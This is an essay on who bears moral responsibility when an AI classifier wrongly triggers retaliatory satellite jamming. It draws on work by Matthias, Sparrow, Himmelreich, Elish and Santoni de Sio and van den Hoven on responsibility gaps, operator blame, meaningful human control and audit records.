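In this case several people made mistakes that an inquiry could find. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took reasonable care. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control. Normally the manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave and transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

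A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour increasingly depends on experience that neither party chose. Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

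The argument is weaker for Country B's rule than for its classifier. Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct the explicit rules in some AI systems, but can only infer from a neural network's behaviour what it has learned. A lawyer could have read Country B's rule and noticed what was missing. Nobody could have read the classifier that way, but its developers chose the mix of training examples and testers could have checked it.

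The gap would be wider if the classifier kept learning after launch. Hayden and colleagues suggest that AI may need to spend years in orbit learning from operators' feedback. By then, the classifier that labelled the failure could differ greatly from the one an official approved. The approval should therefore lapse whenever the classifier changes significantly, so that someone has to test it again.

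Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, then considers who could be responsible. The programmers could not predict the choices of a truly autonomous machine, and they may have warned the buyer about its limits. The commander did not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them.

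Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer, if they are blamed for something they did not control. This conclusion depends on the weapon being far more independent than Country B's jammer. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders the use of a merely unpredictable weapon may remain responsible, as with an artillery shell that lands off target.

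However, Sparrow also describes a problem much closer to Country B's, in which a fighter pilot relies on AI to label other aircraft as friends or enemies, and the label is wrong. The pilot makes the final decision, but Sparrow questions whether the pilot is responsible for a mistake in the information behind it. Requiring a person to approve retaliation would not settle that question.

Sparrow focuses on acts that would normally be war crimes, as does *Lethal Military Robots* by Royakkers and Olsthoorn. Disabling an uncrewed satellite may kill nobody, which makes finding an individual to punish less urgent. But as with the two sailors, people on the ground can die, and retaliation against the wrong state could start a war.

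### Can commanders answer for risks they did not fully control?

One reply, from Schulzke (2013) in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is that the military chain of command can already divide responsibility among a weapon's creators and the civilian and military superiors who oversee its use. This suits Country B, where several groups contributed to the mistake. But each group may accept responsibility only for its own contribution, leaving nobody responsible for the combined result. To avoid this, one person would need a duty to check that the contributions work safely together.

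Himmelreich focuses on the commander and accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if it would happen whenever they gave a certain order and would not happen if they didn't. This has to hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky coincidence doesn't count.

In Himmelreich's view, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets can be responsible for taking the risk of an attack. The commander controls whether that risk exists, because no attack could happen without the order, but does not control which target the weapon hits. Under slightly different conditions, it might have hit another target or none.

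This closely resembles pre-delegation. The people who activated Country B's rule did not choose the date or the target, but without them the jammer could not have acted on its own. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who can really choose whether to deploy the weapon. If the head of government ordered a reluctant commander to activate the rule, the head of government bears more of the responsibility.

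To defend the idea that someone can be responsible for a risk instead of for two deaths, Himmelreich describes a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer doesn't control which victim dies but is clearly responsible. The example shows that chance doesn't remove responsibility, but it doesn't show how much blame Country B's commander deserves. The killer knew that someone would die, whereas the commander may have believed that a false alarm was very unlikely.

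Himmelreich sets aside the question of what a person must know to be responsible, which is often the main question in a satellite crisis. A commander who was told that the classifier made one false accusation in a million had little reason to suspect a problem, while one who was told it made one in ten took a reckless risk. Both gave the same order, so investigators need to know what the commander had been told.

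### The officer with thirty seconds

Another version of the case is the same except that, before the jamming starts, the watch officer's screen shows "Attack by Country A, 93%" and the officer has thirty seconds to veto the response. The officer does nothing, and the sailors die as before.

The officer had the authority to stop the jamming but not to order it. Thirty seconds was enough time to check whether the alert was still in force or whether this was an exercise, but not to have the telemetry analysed or call Country A. The officer would deserve some blame if the screen contained an obvious contradiction or if they had left the desk, but otherwise very little.

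The other people's responsibility hardly changes. The developer, the approving official and the rule's author made the same mistakes in both versions, and Country B still owes reparation. The rule's author may also be at fault for relying on a veto that could not work.

The public may instead blame the nearest operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator in a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control.

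Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Within two weeks, a newspaper attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

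Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone, but also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some blame, but the criminal case left out the company's part in the accident.

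These examples show that operators can take a disproportionate share of the blame, but they do not show how often this happens. Armed forces can also assign too little blame, as when the US Navy disciplined nobody after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

Country B could give its officer a fairer task by requiring the officer's approval for the jamming instead of offering a veto. The jamming would then no longer go ahead just because the officer was confused or busy. Retaliation can usually wait, so an unsure officer could pass the decision to someone with hours to investigate.

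### What counts as meaningful human control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control over an autonomous system, neither of which requires a person to approve every action. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If one of those facts changes, the system's behaviour should change too.

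A system can perform well in tests without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the background. Most of the wolf pictures contained snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. Country B's classifier might similarly have learned to treat any failure near a foreign satellite as an attack.

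The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account. The decision that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

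Other scholars disagree about how close to an attack a person must be. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, some insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while another argues that commanders keep control if they follow targeting procedures such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance but doubt that current procedures give commanders enough understanding.

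Country B fails the tracking condition because its rule responds to a percentage and doesn't account for the two days available for an investigation. It probably fails the tracing condition too, unless someone understood both how developers had trained the classifier and the possible consequences of jamming Country A. The veto doesn't fix either failure, which fits the general warning in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that involving a person does not guarantee effective control.

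Much of a watch officer's duty to check applies before the shift starts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. A pilot should find out beforehand whether the system will let them do what they should in an emergency, and designers should make it possible to find out. Similarly, Country B's officer should ask what the 93% means and practise using the veto. If nobody will tell the officer what the figure means, responsibility moves to those who put the officer in that position.

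Meaningful control does not ensure good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can fully control a system and use it for bad ends. A government could understand its jammer perfectly and still retaliate unlawfully.

### When AI influences the decision to go to war

Most of this debate is about how armed forces fight once a war has begun, but a response to a satellite's failure could start one. Toni Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University, has examined AI's influence on the decision to go to war in work published since 2024. She worries that leaders who see a machine as able to bear responsibility may feel less of it themselves, and so show less restraint. She also warns that a machine's prediction of an attack could make striking first seem permissible.

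These arguments concern what might happen, not how leaders have been observed to behave. But an inquiry after the event can't fix the danger they describe. Country B's cabinet may have thought it was choosing a technical setting for a jammer when it approved the rule, but it was deciding to act against another state based on a classifier's output. The document the cabinet signs should therefore state plainly that if the classifier is wrong, the country will attack the communications of an innocent state.

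### Does a more painful response need a person in the loop?

Hayden and colleagues suggest that more painful responses may need an accountable human in the loop, but accountability and being in the loop don't always go together. The person who wrote a rule can be accountable without being in the loop, and it would be unfair to hold someone in the loop accountable for a decision they had no means of checking.

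The pain a response is meant to cause is also an unreliable guide. An hour of jamming seems mild, but it was fatal in Country B's case because of who else used the satellite. Destroying a defunct satellite might hurt its owner very little and still leave dangerous debris. A better test is how much harm the response could do, including to third parties, if the government has blamed the wrong state. By that test, retaliation needs an accountable person with enough time and evidence to change the outcome.

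The best argument for pre-delegation is that it could produce more careful decisions. A group of officials, lawyers and engineers with six months to prepare can consult allies, study past mistakes and decide which satellites should never be targets, while an officer who has to choose in the middle of the night cannot. A signed rule also records who approved the policy, whereas people may remember a hurried conversation differently.

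Governments have delegated even nuclear decisions in advance. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some senior US commanders to use nuclear weapons in retaliation if an attack left no time or means to reach him. Unlike Country B's jammer, which checked only whether 93 was greater than 90, a commander who received a confusing report could question whether Eisenhower's conditions applied and decide to wait.

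Careful drafting can't solve the problem of attribution either. A government can decide in advance what response would be proportionate, but it can't know who will be guilty of an attack that hasn't happened. Dodging and rerouting don't depend on knowing who attacked, so they are better suited to pre-delegation. A government could authorise AI in advance to preserve evidence, protect other satellites and prepare options, but require a person to order any retaliation. If it fears its leaders may be cut off, it can name commanders to take over the decision.

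Since leaders would usually survive an attack on satellites, any extra deterrence from an automatic threat is unlikely to be worth the risk of punishing the wrong state.

### What records and reviews would each arrangement need?

Reliable records would help investigators separate bad luck from negligence. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that an audit trail can strengthen accountability by providing evidence for judging a commander. Filler also argues that commanders must reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, and that those who authorise a system they can't reliably understand in the setting where it is used remain morally culpable.

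Hayden and colleagues note that their three properties (performance, vulnerability and explainability) belong to a longer list from a US commission on AI, which also includes auditability and traceability. For retaliation, those two may matter as much as explainability. An explanation gives the reasons for an output, while a record lets investigators check whether anyone tested the system and who knew about its faults.

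| When | If a person orders each response | If a rule authorises the response in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Record test results, known faults and the officer's training | Also record who wrote and approved the rule, what objections they heard and which cases it should exclude |
| During the event | Save what the screen showed, how long the officer had, whom they contacted and which options they rejected | Save the software version, the readings that met each condition and any attempt to stop the action |
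| Afterwards | Have independent reviewers examine the decision and the evidence | Also suspend the rule until the review ends |
| At regular intervals | Test officers with false recommendations | Renew or cancel the rule, and test it against past failures |

Country B's engineers could have exposed the mistake by testing the rule against past failures. They could have run the classifier and the rule on every satellite failure with a known accidental cause, treating each as if it had happened during an alert. Any time the jammer would have fired would have been a false accusation. Few of these accidents may have happened near a foreign satellite, so the engineers should also have simulated some that did. A single false accusation would have been a reason not to activate the rule, though finding none would not have proved it safe.

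A rule can also stay in force after the leader who approved it has left office. If nobody tells the new leader about it, the country could retaliate under a policy that its head of government has never considered. Approval should therefore expire after a fixed period or when the government changes, whichever comes first. A leader who renews the rule then takes responsibility for it, and the former leader remains answerable for any harm it caused before the renewal.

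Independent reviewers need access to secret records and should not report to the officials who approved the system. Country A is unlikely to accept an inquiry that Country B conducts entirely in private, so Country B should share as much evidence as it can, including the telemetry that revealed the debris strike. The records also have to cover the months before the event, because if they begin when the alarm sounds, the officer with the veto will seem to be the only person who made a decision.
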